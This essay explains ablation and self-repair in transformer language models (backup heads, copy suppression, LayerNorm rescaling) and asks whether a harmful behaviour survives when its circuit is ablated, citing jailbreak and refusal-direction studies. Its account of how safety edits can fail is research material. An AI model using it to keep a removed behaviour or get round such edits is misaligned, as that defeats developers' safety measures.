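# Can a language model restore a harmful behaviour after its circuit is ablated?

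## What ablation is and why it is used to make models safer

Ablation is a way of studying a trained neural network by disabling one of its parts and measuring how the output changes. In a language model, the part may be as small as one neuron or as large as a whole layer. Researchers mainly use ablation to find which parts a task depends on, since the network should do worse at the task without them. Ablation could also be used to make a model safer. If developers can find the parts that produce a harmful behaviour, they can switch them off.

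The plan works only if the rest of the network does not compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, one at a time, and found that later layers changed their output in ways that cancelled much of the damage. This compensation, which researchers call self-repair, happened without retraining, within a single forward pass (the computation that predicts the next word of a text). McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair on statements of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, so their result leaves open whether anything similar can restore a harmful behaviour.

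### One prompt through a transformer

The dataset that McGrath and colleagues used includes the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A language model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model then converts the vector at the last position, "of", into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next, so a model that completes the sentence correctly gives "baseball" the highest logit. Researchers often report a logit margin instead, which is the logit for "baseball" minus the logit for a competing answer, such as "basketball".

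Most current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains two kinds of components. Attention heads move information between positions, so information about "Wagner" can reach the position of "of". An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer consists of thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates MLP layers with the retrieval of facts. For the Wagner prompt, MLP layers plausibly supply facts about the player and attention heads move the relevant one to the end of the sentence, though the two roles are not so clearly separated in real models.

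Heads and MLP layers do not hand their results to one another directly. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At one position in a model with $L$ layers, its final value is

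$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads of layer $\ell$ add, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP layer adds. Anything that contributes a term to this sum, whether a layer, a head or a single neuron, counts as a component.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one component's term and keep the others. But whatever a component adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that heads communicate across many layers. Ablating a head in layer 5 can therefore change the output of a head in layer 20.

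A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found a small one in a two-layer model. When the model reads the sequence A B C A B, an attention head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each token. A head in the second layer uses this information to find what followed the earlier B, and raises the score for C as the next token.

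### Kinds of ablation

Zero ablation, the simplest form, replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a batch of text. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the model on another sentence, saves the head's output, and pastes it into the run on the Honus Wagner sentence. Using only one other sentence gives a noisy result, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. The other sentence can also be nearly identical to the original, with a basketball player's name in place of Wagner's. The swap then removes only what distinguishes the two sentences.

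The choice between these methods matters. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest avoiding zero ablation because it can change the overall size of the residual stream considerably, leaving the model in a state that perhaps no real text would produce. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used pairs of true and false statements to place every intervention on a single scale. At +1 a component keeps its normal signal, at 0 it carries nothing that distinguishes the true statement from the false one, and at −1 it carries the signal of the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation landed at different points on this scale from one prompt to the next, so a researcher who reports having removed a component may have removed more or less of its signal than intended. The choice of method need not change a study's findings, however.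 Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

Two other forms change what the researcher removes. Edge ablation, which usually goes by the name of path patching, replaces the signal only on the connection between one component and another. The head in layer 20 then receives a substitute for the output of the head in layer 5, while every other component still receives the original. Directional ablation does not target a component at all. The researcher picks a direction in the space of activations (the vectors a model computes as it runs), represents it by a vector $\hat r$ of length one, and subtracts from the residual stream whatever lies along it:

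$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

The method suits behaviours that seem to depend on one direction to which many components contribute. Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known case. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may not be the model's only representation of it, so the information may remain along other directions.

An ablation can be applied at run time or made in the weights, the numbers set by training. At run time, extra code intercepts and overwrites the activations during each forward pass, so switching off the code restores the original model. To ablate in the weights, the developer edits them once and distributes the edited model. For example, setting a head's output matrix to zero permanently zero-ablates that head. *The Pain Axis* (2026) ablated a direction in the weights by projecting it out of every matrix that adds to the residual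 stream (the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers). It then checked layer by layer, during text generation, that the direction had disappeared from the activations. Resample ablation has no simple permanent form, because its replacement values come from another run of the model. An edit can also rescale weights rather than delete anything, and *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes one that uses a circuit to decide which weights to rescale.

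A permanent edit does not by itself prevent self-repair, because the later components still receive the altered stream and respond as they would if code had altered it while the model was running.

### The safety argument and what it assumes

Using ablation to make a model safer takes four steps, each of which relies on an assumption. Researchers locate the components that cause the harmful behaviour, remove them, check that the behaviour is gone, and check that the model's other abilities remain.

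To locate a circuit, researchers ablate a set of components $S$ and record how far some measure $M$ of the behaviour falls, for instance a logit margin:

$$\text{importance}(S) = M(\text{intact model}) - M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated}).$$

Faster methods estimate this score from gradients without running each ablation. The assumption is that every component that carries the behaviour will score high. In practice a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, who add that many behaviours run through redundant pathways. The circuit found also depends on the search method. When Li and Subramani searched for circuits for the same tasks with two standard methods, the resulting sets of heads and MLP layers had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Self-repair can also cause components to be left out of the circuit, because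 a component gets a low score if the model compensates for its loss. Rushing and Nanda consider this a modest problem for the most important components, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, but they expect some errors among borderline ones.

Ablation assumes that the remaining components will not compensate for the ones removed. Self-repair breaks this assumption, though not every ablation fails because of it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers tried to stop models from complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. Turning selected attention heads up or down gave weak and inconsistent results. Ablating the top-ranked heads reduced harmful compliance much further and left benign behaviour mostly unchanged. The safety argument for ablation therefore held up fairly well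 on the prompts tested.

To show convincingly that ablation has removed a harmful behaviour, researchers need a test that would detect the behaviour and a model that reliably showed it beforehand. *The Pain Axis* illustrates the second condition. The researchers could produce expressions of distress by amplifying a direction in the models, but after they removed it, 24 of 25 models responded to aversive scenarios much as before. They consider this result less informative than they had hoped, because the models showed no distress at baseline on neutral prompts, which left little for the ablation to remove.

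Whether a model keeps its other abilities after ablation depends on how specialised the ablated components are. Li and Subramani tested this in five models on six harmless tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But when the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points with the second search method, because the circuits shared most of their components. When the circuits consisted of single neurons, the gap widened to 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, the neurons that mattered were mostly different from one example of a task to the next, and those that recurred in at least half the examples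 made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

Removing whole heads and layers may therefore damage unrelated abilities, while removing neurons may block one phrasing of a harmful request but not another. Li and Subramani did not test harmful behaviour, and they note that their results apply less directly to methods that remove directions.

### Direct effect, total effect and the size of self-repair

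A head's output is added to the final sum, where it may directly raise the score for "baseball". Later components also take that output as input, which may change their own contributions. The head's direct effect is what its output alone adds to the score, with every other component held at its original value. Its total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the head and let later components change in response.

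An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect. To get the direct effect, the researchers in *Successor Heads* (2023) made the substitution only at the end of the model: they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and added the ablated output in its place, so that no later component could react. The calculation is simple because the final step from stream to logits is nearly linear. If $c$ is the head's output and $w$ is the vector that converts the stream into the logit for "baseball", then the direct effect is the dot product $w \cdot c$. (The model also rescales the stream just before this step. Researchers hold the scale fixed when they compute direct effects.)

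One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation takes away the component's own contribution and may also disrupt the components that relied on it. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most prompts and layers. Rushing and Nanda turn the discrepancy into a measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect.

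In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation reduces that to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. If the rest of the model didn't compensate, the token's logit would also fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60% of the lost direct effect.

A fall of 0.7 would instead give a value of −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components do worse without the head. A rise of 0.1 would give 0.6, which is more than the head originally contributed. Rushing and Nanda saw this kind of overcorrection on some tokens. They are wary of using percentages as a summary because dividing by the direct effect often gives extreme values.

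Even partial repair can matter for safety. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request, and the first word of a compliant answer leads the first word of a refusal by 0.4 logits. A developer ablates a head that contributes 0.5 to this margin, expecting the margin to fall to −0.1 and the model to refuse. But if the model repairs 60% of the loss, the margin only falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A model that always picks the highest-scoring word would then still begin with the compliant word. With an initial margin of 0.1, the same ablation would make the model refuse despite the repair, so 60% repair in logits does not mean that 60% of harmful answers return.

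The formula also adds up all changes after the ablated head, whatever their cause. A later component may have taken over the head's function. Or a component that opposed the head in the intact model may now oppose it less, which raises the score even though nothing has replaced the head. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in a small model, found that these two responses have qualitatively different mechanisms.

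### Why a behaviour may survive or return

If a harmful behaviour still appears after a developer has ablated its circuit, there are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

After the ablation, a backup component may have taken over, which contributes little while the main circuit works and more once it is gone. Only this case is self-repair in the sense that another component takes over. The evidence for it is that a later component has a larger direct effect in the ablated run than in the intact run, with the same prompt and weights. McGrath and colleagues saw such an increase in attention layer 20 of their model after ablating an earlier attention layer.

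Alternatively, the developer may have missed a parallel route, a second pathway that already carried the behaviour before the ablation and whose contribution need not change afterwards. Suppose the margin in favour of compliance in the invented case above had been 1.1, with 0.5 from the ablated head and 0.6 from elsewhere. The ablation would reduce the margin by the full 0.5, so self-repair would be zero, but the compliant word would still be ahead by 0.6. Such routes may well be common, given how much redundancy ablation studies find. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites work in which researchers could remove 70 to 90% of the attention heads in BERT, an older language model, with minimal loss of performance. This figure is not enough to tell whether the remaining heads were already sufficient or became so after the removal, which requires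 comparing their contributions before and after.

A third possibility is that the test measured the wrong thing. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives an example involving a desirable behaviour, refusal. The researchers ablated a set of safety-related neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and classified its responses to 520 harmful requests. The model still refused, but instead of saying it couldn't assist, it mostly stated that the act was illegal and unethical. A test that searched for the usual phrases would have wrongly indicated that refusal was gone, when the ablation had mainly changed its wording. The same mistake with a harmful behaviour would lead a developer to certify a removal that had not happened.

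Finally, the behaviour may have returned because someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) after the ablation. This can happen even if the ablation worked perfectly at first. This return is relearning, not self-repair, because the fine-tuning changed the weights. A developer can tell the two apart by running the ablated model again with the weights it had before fine-tuning.

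## Components that take over after an ablation

The first known example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. For this prompt, the logit margin is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

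### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. At the second "John", heads in the earlier layers record that the name has appeared before, and where. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next word. The information steers later heads, called name-movers, away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, which raises its logit.

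Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most of the copying (the first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head). Wang and colleagues found them by path patching. For each head in turn, they replaced the output it sends directly to the logits with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the margin fell. An attention head's attention weights sum to one across the tokens it can attend to, and the name-movers placed an average of 0.59 on the correct name. When the researchers passed a name through a name-mover's learned weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

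### The discovery of the backup heads

Most roles in the circuit belonged to several heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some name-movers. To check, they ablated all three known name-movers at once. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name to output and kept the rest. The margin fell by only 5%, much less than one would expect from ablating the heads with the largest positive direct effects in the model.

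Path patching on the ablated model showed that this happened because heads that had raised the margin only slightly before the ablation were now its main contributors. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name-mover heads. They chose the heads that had no other role in the circuit and changed the margin by more than 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary.

Only four of the eight heads that take over (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to "Mary" and copy the name much as the name-movers do. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out what makes these heads respond to the ablation.

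### How much the backups contribute

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured in more detail how backups take over from name-movers. They used four samples of 96 prompts, all from one sentence template, and zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Removing the three name-movers lowered the average margin from 2.57 to 2.29. At those margins, the model gave "Mary" about 13 times the probability of "John" before the removal and about 10 times after it.

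The margin is a sum of direct effects, so it can be split among the components. The last line before the total is calculated from the other lines by subtraction.

| Components | Intact model | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| MLP layers and token embeddings | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
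| Logit margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name-movers had supplied almost the whole margin, so removing them would have left only about 0.05, close to even odds between the two names, if no other component had responded. But the rest of the model made up 2.24 of the 2.52 lost, or 89%.

The backups nearly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and this increase accounts for about half of the recovery. Only the increase counts as self-repair, because the initial 0.57 did not depend on the ablation. The other half came from the remaining 133 heads, which as a group lowered the correct name's score in the intact model and raised it after the ablation. Some of that change probably came from heads that still lowered the score but did so less, since *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally lower it.

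When Gong and colleagues weakened the name-movers in steps, the backups also responded more strongly at each step. With the name-movers at half strength, the backups' outputs were about 8% larger than in the intact model, and with the name-movers fully off they were 15% larger. The outputs of randomly chosen heads changed by less than 1%. A developer who only weakens a circuit to avoid side effects might therefore still trigger some repair.

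Rescaling may account for some of the rise in the table. The model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits, so removing three large contributions can magnify whatever remains. To test this, Gong and colleagues fixed the scale throughout the model at its value before the ablation. They measured how much more each backup mattered once the name-movers were gone, by ablating the backup as well and recording the change in the model's output. About 81% of this increase remained with the scale fixed, so rescaling explains only a small part of it.

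### Testing whether the backups cause the recovery

A rise in a component's contribution doesn't show that the rise was necessary. If the backups had stayed as they were, other heads might have compensated and left the margin at 2.29. To find out, researchers have to prevent the backups from responding and see whether the margin falls.

Ablating the backups together with the name-movers would not isolate their response, because it would also take away the 0.57 that they contribute in the intact model. Gong and colleagues froze them instead. They ran the intact model and saved each backup's output at the last token. Then they ran the model on the same prompt with the name-movers ablated, and overwrote the backups' outputs with the saved ones. The backups therefore contributed what they normally do but could not react to the ablation. The cost of freezing a set of heads $X$ after ablating the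 name-movers $S$ is

$$L(X) = m(S \text{ ablated}) - m(S \text{ ablated}, X \text{ frozen}),$$

where $m$ is the logit margin.

Preventing the eight backups from responding lowered the margin by 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. The drop equals their contribution in the intact model only by coincidence. The two runs differ only in whether the backups could respond, so the response must have caused the difference. The rise in the table could not establish this because it doesn't show what would have happened without the response.

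The loss from freezing the backup heads is only about half of the 1.11 by which their contribution rose. Gong and colleagues do not explain the gap. A likely reason is that later components make up some of the loss in a second round of repair.

Their control experiments also suggest that the eight backups don't account for all of the recovery. Freezing eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the four samples, so some random sets must have had a considerable effect. Freezing the eight heads that a standard gradient-based method ranked as most important in the intact model lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was on the list of backups. Those heads didn't necessarily take over the name-movers' work. Freezing a head that normally reduces the correct name's score would also lower the margin, because the head would keep reducing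 that score at full strength.

Another concern is circularity. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups because they mattered after the name-movers were removed, so their contribution would be expected to rise. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and whose weights copy names, but which contribute little to the margin. Five heads qualified, including three of the original eight. After the name-movers were removed, freezing these five lowered the margin by 0.51, while freezing control heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.13. The controls had about as much influence as the five in the intact model, so neither layer nor prior importance explains the difference. This is probably the best evidence that GPT-2 small has backup heads in the sense defined earlier.

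Finding the backups is not enough to let a developer remove the behaviour. Ablating the three name-movers reduced the model's margin for the correct name by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups reduced it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate reductions, so each group seems to compensate for the loss of the other. Even then, about half of the original margin remained, and the model preferred the correct name on 71% of the prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

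Wang and colleagues had already found signs that their circuit was incomplete. Run on its own, with all other heads ablated, it reached 87% of the full model's margin, which looks like a good account of the behaviour. They then removed a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ and compared the average margins $F$ that remained:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

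If the circuit contained everything relevant, it and the full model should respond alike when any set of heads $K$ is removed from both. They did for random choices of $K$. But when the researchers searched for the sets that made the two differ most, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several roles and had no obvious interpretation. A circuit can therefore account for most of a behaviour in the intact model and still poorly predict what the model does after an ablation.

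### The Hydra effect in a larger model

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and choosing between two names is a narrow task. McGrath and colleagues saw other components take over after an ablation in a model more than fifty times larger, a 32-layer member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used resample ablation on whole attention and MLP layers and tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, including the Honus Wagner prompt.

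One study compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. Both were measured as changes in the logit of the intact model's most likely token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The two measures correlated poorly in all except the late layers.

Part of this disagreement arises because early layers add almost nothing to the answer directly but supply information that later layers need. Removing them therefore does great damage despite their small direct effect. This doesn't explain why removing many other layers did less damage than their direct effects would suggest. Components after those layers must have made up for the loss.

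To find components that take over after an ablation, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every layer in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recorded the effects again. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than before, while the contributions of the other later attention layers barely changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the token's score now lowered it less.

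A toy model shows how takeover can make the two measures disagree. Let $u$ be what a component normally adds to the answer's score and $x$ what it adds in a given run, so that $x = u$ in the intact model and $x = 0$ after an ablation. A later component adds $f$, which depends on both, and the final score is

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

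The score equals $u$ in both runs. The first component has a direct effect of $u$ but a total effect of zero, so someone who relied on ablation would wrongly conclude that it contributes nothing. Someone who studied only the intact model would conclude the same about the later component. The backups in GPT-2 small are a milder case, since they already contribute something before the ablation and make up only part of the loss.

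McGrath and colleagues describe their individual examples as largely anecdotal. In the second half of the paper they therefore ablated every layer in turn on every prompt and added up the changes in the direct effects (DE) of the later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later attention layers}} \Delta\text{DE} \; + \sum_{\text{later MLP layers}} \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. This figure combines takeover by attention layers with the effect of MLP layers lowering the token's score less than before, and the paper gives no average for takeover alone. The attention layers' share of the compensation was considerably larger when the researchers ablated an early layer. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

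At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance. This means that the response tracked the lost direct effect very closely from one prompt to the next, not that the model repaired 92% of the damage. McGrath and colleagues credit this result to the Hydra effect, their name for the increase in later attention layers' effects after an ablation, but their breakdown by layer type suggests that very little of the response at layer 23 came from other components taking over.

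The name "Hydra effect" overstates the finding. The Hydra of Greek myth grew two heads for each one cut off, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that sometimes only one head grows in importance and that the total effect still falls on average. In their fitted trend, compensation was smaller than the lost direct effect for every attention layer they ablated past layer 13.

The experiment ablated whole layers, so it could not show which heads in layer 20 responded, or whether the same heads would respond on other prompts. It also could not show whether layer 20 replaced only layer 18's lost contribution to the answer's score, or also the information that other layers would have read from layer 18. This difference could matter a great deal for a harmful behaviour. Writing working malware takes many steps of computation, and a higher score for one token would not restore the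 ability if the information needed for the later steps were still missing.

### Why a model would have backups

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen activations at each step. Because dropout trains the network not to depend on any one activation, backups would be a natural result.

The larger model repaired itself even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout or the related techniques that skip whole layers during training. This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues write that their result disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small, a different model whose backup heads researchers identified individually.

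It is unclear why a model trained without dropout would spend capacity on self-repair, since no layer goes missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come during training. If an update occasionally breaks a component, a network that can work around the damage would do better than one that can't. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. They also mention an explanation that others have proposed, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

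In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts may look redundant when researchers study them on a narrow range of text. The backup heads might do something different in most contexts and overlap with the name-movers only on sentences like the one about Mary and John. If so, components that training never shaped as backups could restore an ablated behaviour, and a developer could not expect to recognise them by what they usually do.

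Self-repair also happens outside specially built prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text and found that models from several families partly made up for the loss of many heads in their later layers. Their averages cover only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, so two heads could overlap on some kinds of text and do different work elsewhere.

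## Suppression that relaxes after an ablation

Backup heads account for only part of GPT-2 small's recovery on the name task. Heads that normally lower the correct name's score also contribute. Ablating the name-movers leaves these heads with less to counteract, so they lower the score less and the ablation does less damage than expected.

In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later component that depends on it subtracts $0.7x$, so together they add $0.3x$. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one may stop subtracting, and the logit then falls by only $0.3x$. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 70% of the lost direct effect. But the pair now contributes nothing, so no component has taken over the early one's role. The repair looks large because the early component's direct effect, $x$, was larger than its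 net effect, $0.3x$.

A component like the later one is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes a signal in the intact model and opposes it less once the signal is gone. A backup can keep a behaviour going by itself, while a counterweight that relaxes only stops holding back whatever else supports the behaviour. Developers need to know which one they are dealing with, because ablating a backup along with the main circuit should weaken the behaviour further, but ablating a counterweight could strengthen it by removing any remaining opposition.

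### Copy suppression

The suppressing component that researchers understand best is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the subject of *Copy Suppression*. Language models often predict that a word from earlier in the text will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love". Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the first "love" and lowering the logit for that word, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

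The researchers first looked for this mechanism in the head's weights, using simplified inputs for every token in the vocabulary. When the input represented a prediction of some token, the head attended most strongly to that same token in 96% of cases. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

They then checked how much of the head's work on ordinary web text this mechanism explains. They stripped everything except copy suppression from the head's output and measured how far the model's predictions moved, compared with mean-ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

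$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}},$$

where $D$ is the average change in the model's predicted probabilities, measured as a KL divergence. The result was 76.9%. Copy suppression is therefore the head's main job, and its part in self-repair on the name task is a side effect.

On the name task, the name-movers raise the score for "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. When the name-movers are ablated, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and lowers the score less. The name-movers' output also makes the backup heads attend less to the name, so without that output the backups attend to it more and copy it. Both responses raise the margin, but head 10.7 does so by subtracting less from the score for "Mary", while the backups add to it.

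It is still unclear what the backups respond to. The researchers took the name-movers' output, removed the direction that raises the correct name's logit, and passed the result to the later heads. Most backups hardly changed, so some other part of the name-movers' output must control them. Even head 10.7 depended only partly on that direction.

Compensation can also preserve a restraint on the model's output. GPT-2 small has two copy-suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and head 11.10 reads the residual stream after head 10.7 has written to it. If head 10.7 is ablated, the repeated word keeps more of its score, and head 11.10 suppresses it more strongly.

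### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ran their main single-head experiment on Pythia-1B, a small open model, using text from its training set, the Pile. They resample-ablated each head, replacing its output with its output on an unrelated piece of text. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B, using less text for the larger models.

The repair was usually partial, and its size varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. On some tokens the model repaired almost nothing, and on others it gained more than it had lost, so it predicted the correct token better without the head. One of these heads, 20.14, had a considerable direct effect, but that effect barely correlated with the fall in the logit. A developer therefore cannot use an average repair rate to predict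 what will happen on one harmful prompt.

Some of this repair came from MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in their model lowered the top token's score less after an ablation, and suggested that these layers normally erase information from the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, picked out the neuron in that layer that repaired the most. On most of the tokens they examined, this neuron lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's score, so measuring only its total effect would have missed the suppression by individual neurons.

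A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. A developer therefore could not list a model's erasure neurons once and expect the same ones to respond to every prompt.

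Anti-erasure is only part of what happens in these layers. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last MLP layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, the largest model whose neurons they studied, only the top repairing neuron typically had a negative effect before the ablation, so the other repairing neurons may have been doing something other than anti-erasure.

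### How rescaling lifts the remaining logits

Rushing and Nanda found repair even after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLP layers in Pythia models run in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, can compensate for the loss of these heads.

LayerNorm divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If $r$ is the final stream and $w$ is the vector for the correct token, the token's logit is $r \cdot w / S$. (Rushing and Nanda absorb the other parts of LayerNorm into the model's weights.) Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale from $S$ to $S'$. The change in the logit is then

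$$\Delta\text{logit} = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{S'} - \frac{r \cdot w}{S}.$$

The change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale, is $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta h \cdot w / S$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the scale stays the same, the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta\text{DE}$. If the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the first term magnifies the existing logit.

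Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has repaired 0.19, or 38% of the loss. A 2% change in scale can repair this much because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only 5% of that.

Removing a head shortens the stream when the head's output points partly the same way as the rest. If the head's output is $h$, the new squared length is

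$$|r - h|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + |h|^2.$$

If the stream has length 100, the head's output has length 5 and their dot product is 200, removing the output shortens the stream to about 98.1, which gives the ratio of 1.02 used above. Resample ablation also adds a replacement output, but this is unlikely to point in the same direction as the stream, so it does little to restore the stream's length. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, compared with 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

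However, rescaling also magnifies the logits of competing tokens. Suppose a competitor in the example has a logit of 8, to which the head contributes nothing. The margin starts at 2 and would fall to 1.5 without rescaling. With rescaling it falls to 1.53, so a 38% repair of the correct token's logit becomes a 6% repair of the margin. Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the final rescaling cannot by itself make a compliant word overtake a refusal. It only slightly changes the probabilities from which the model samples, but rescaling before earlier layers can change what those layers compute.

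Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They averaged over the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if the model repairs 60% of a direct effect in total, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

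### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, which is that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model and this opposition weakens when the signal is ablated. An ordinary ablation cannot test this idea well because it compares the model only with and without the signal. A component that switches on suddenly could look the same in both states as one that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

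The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

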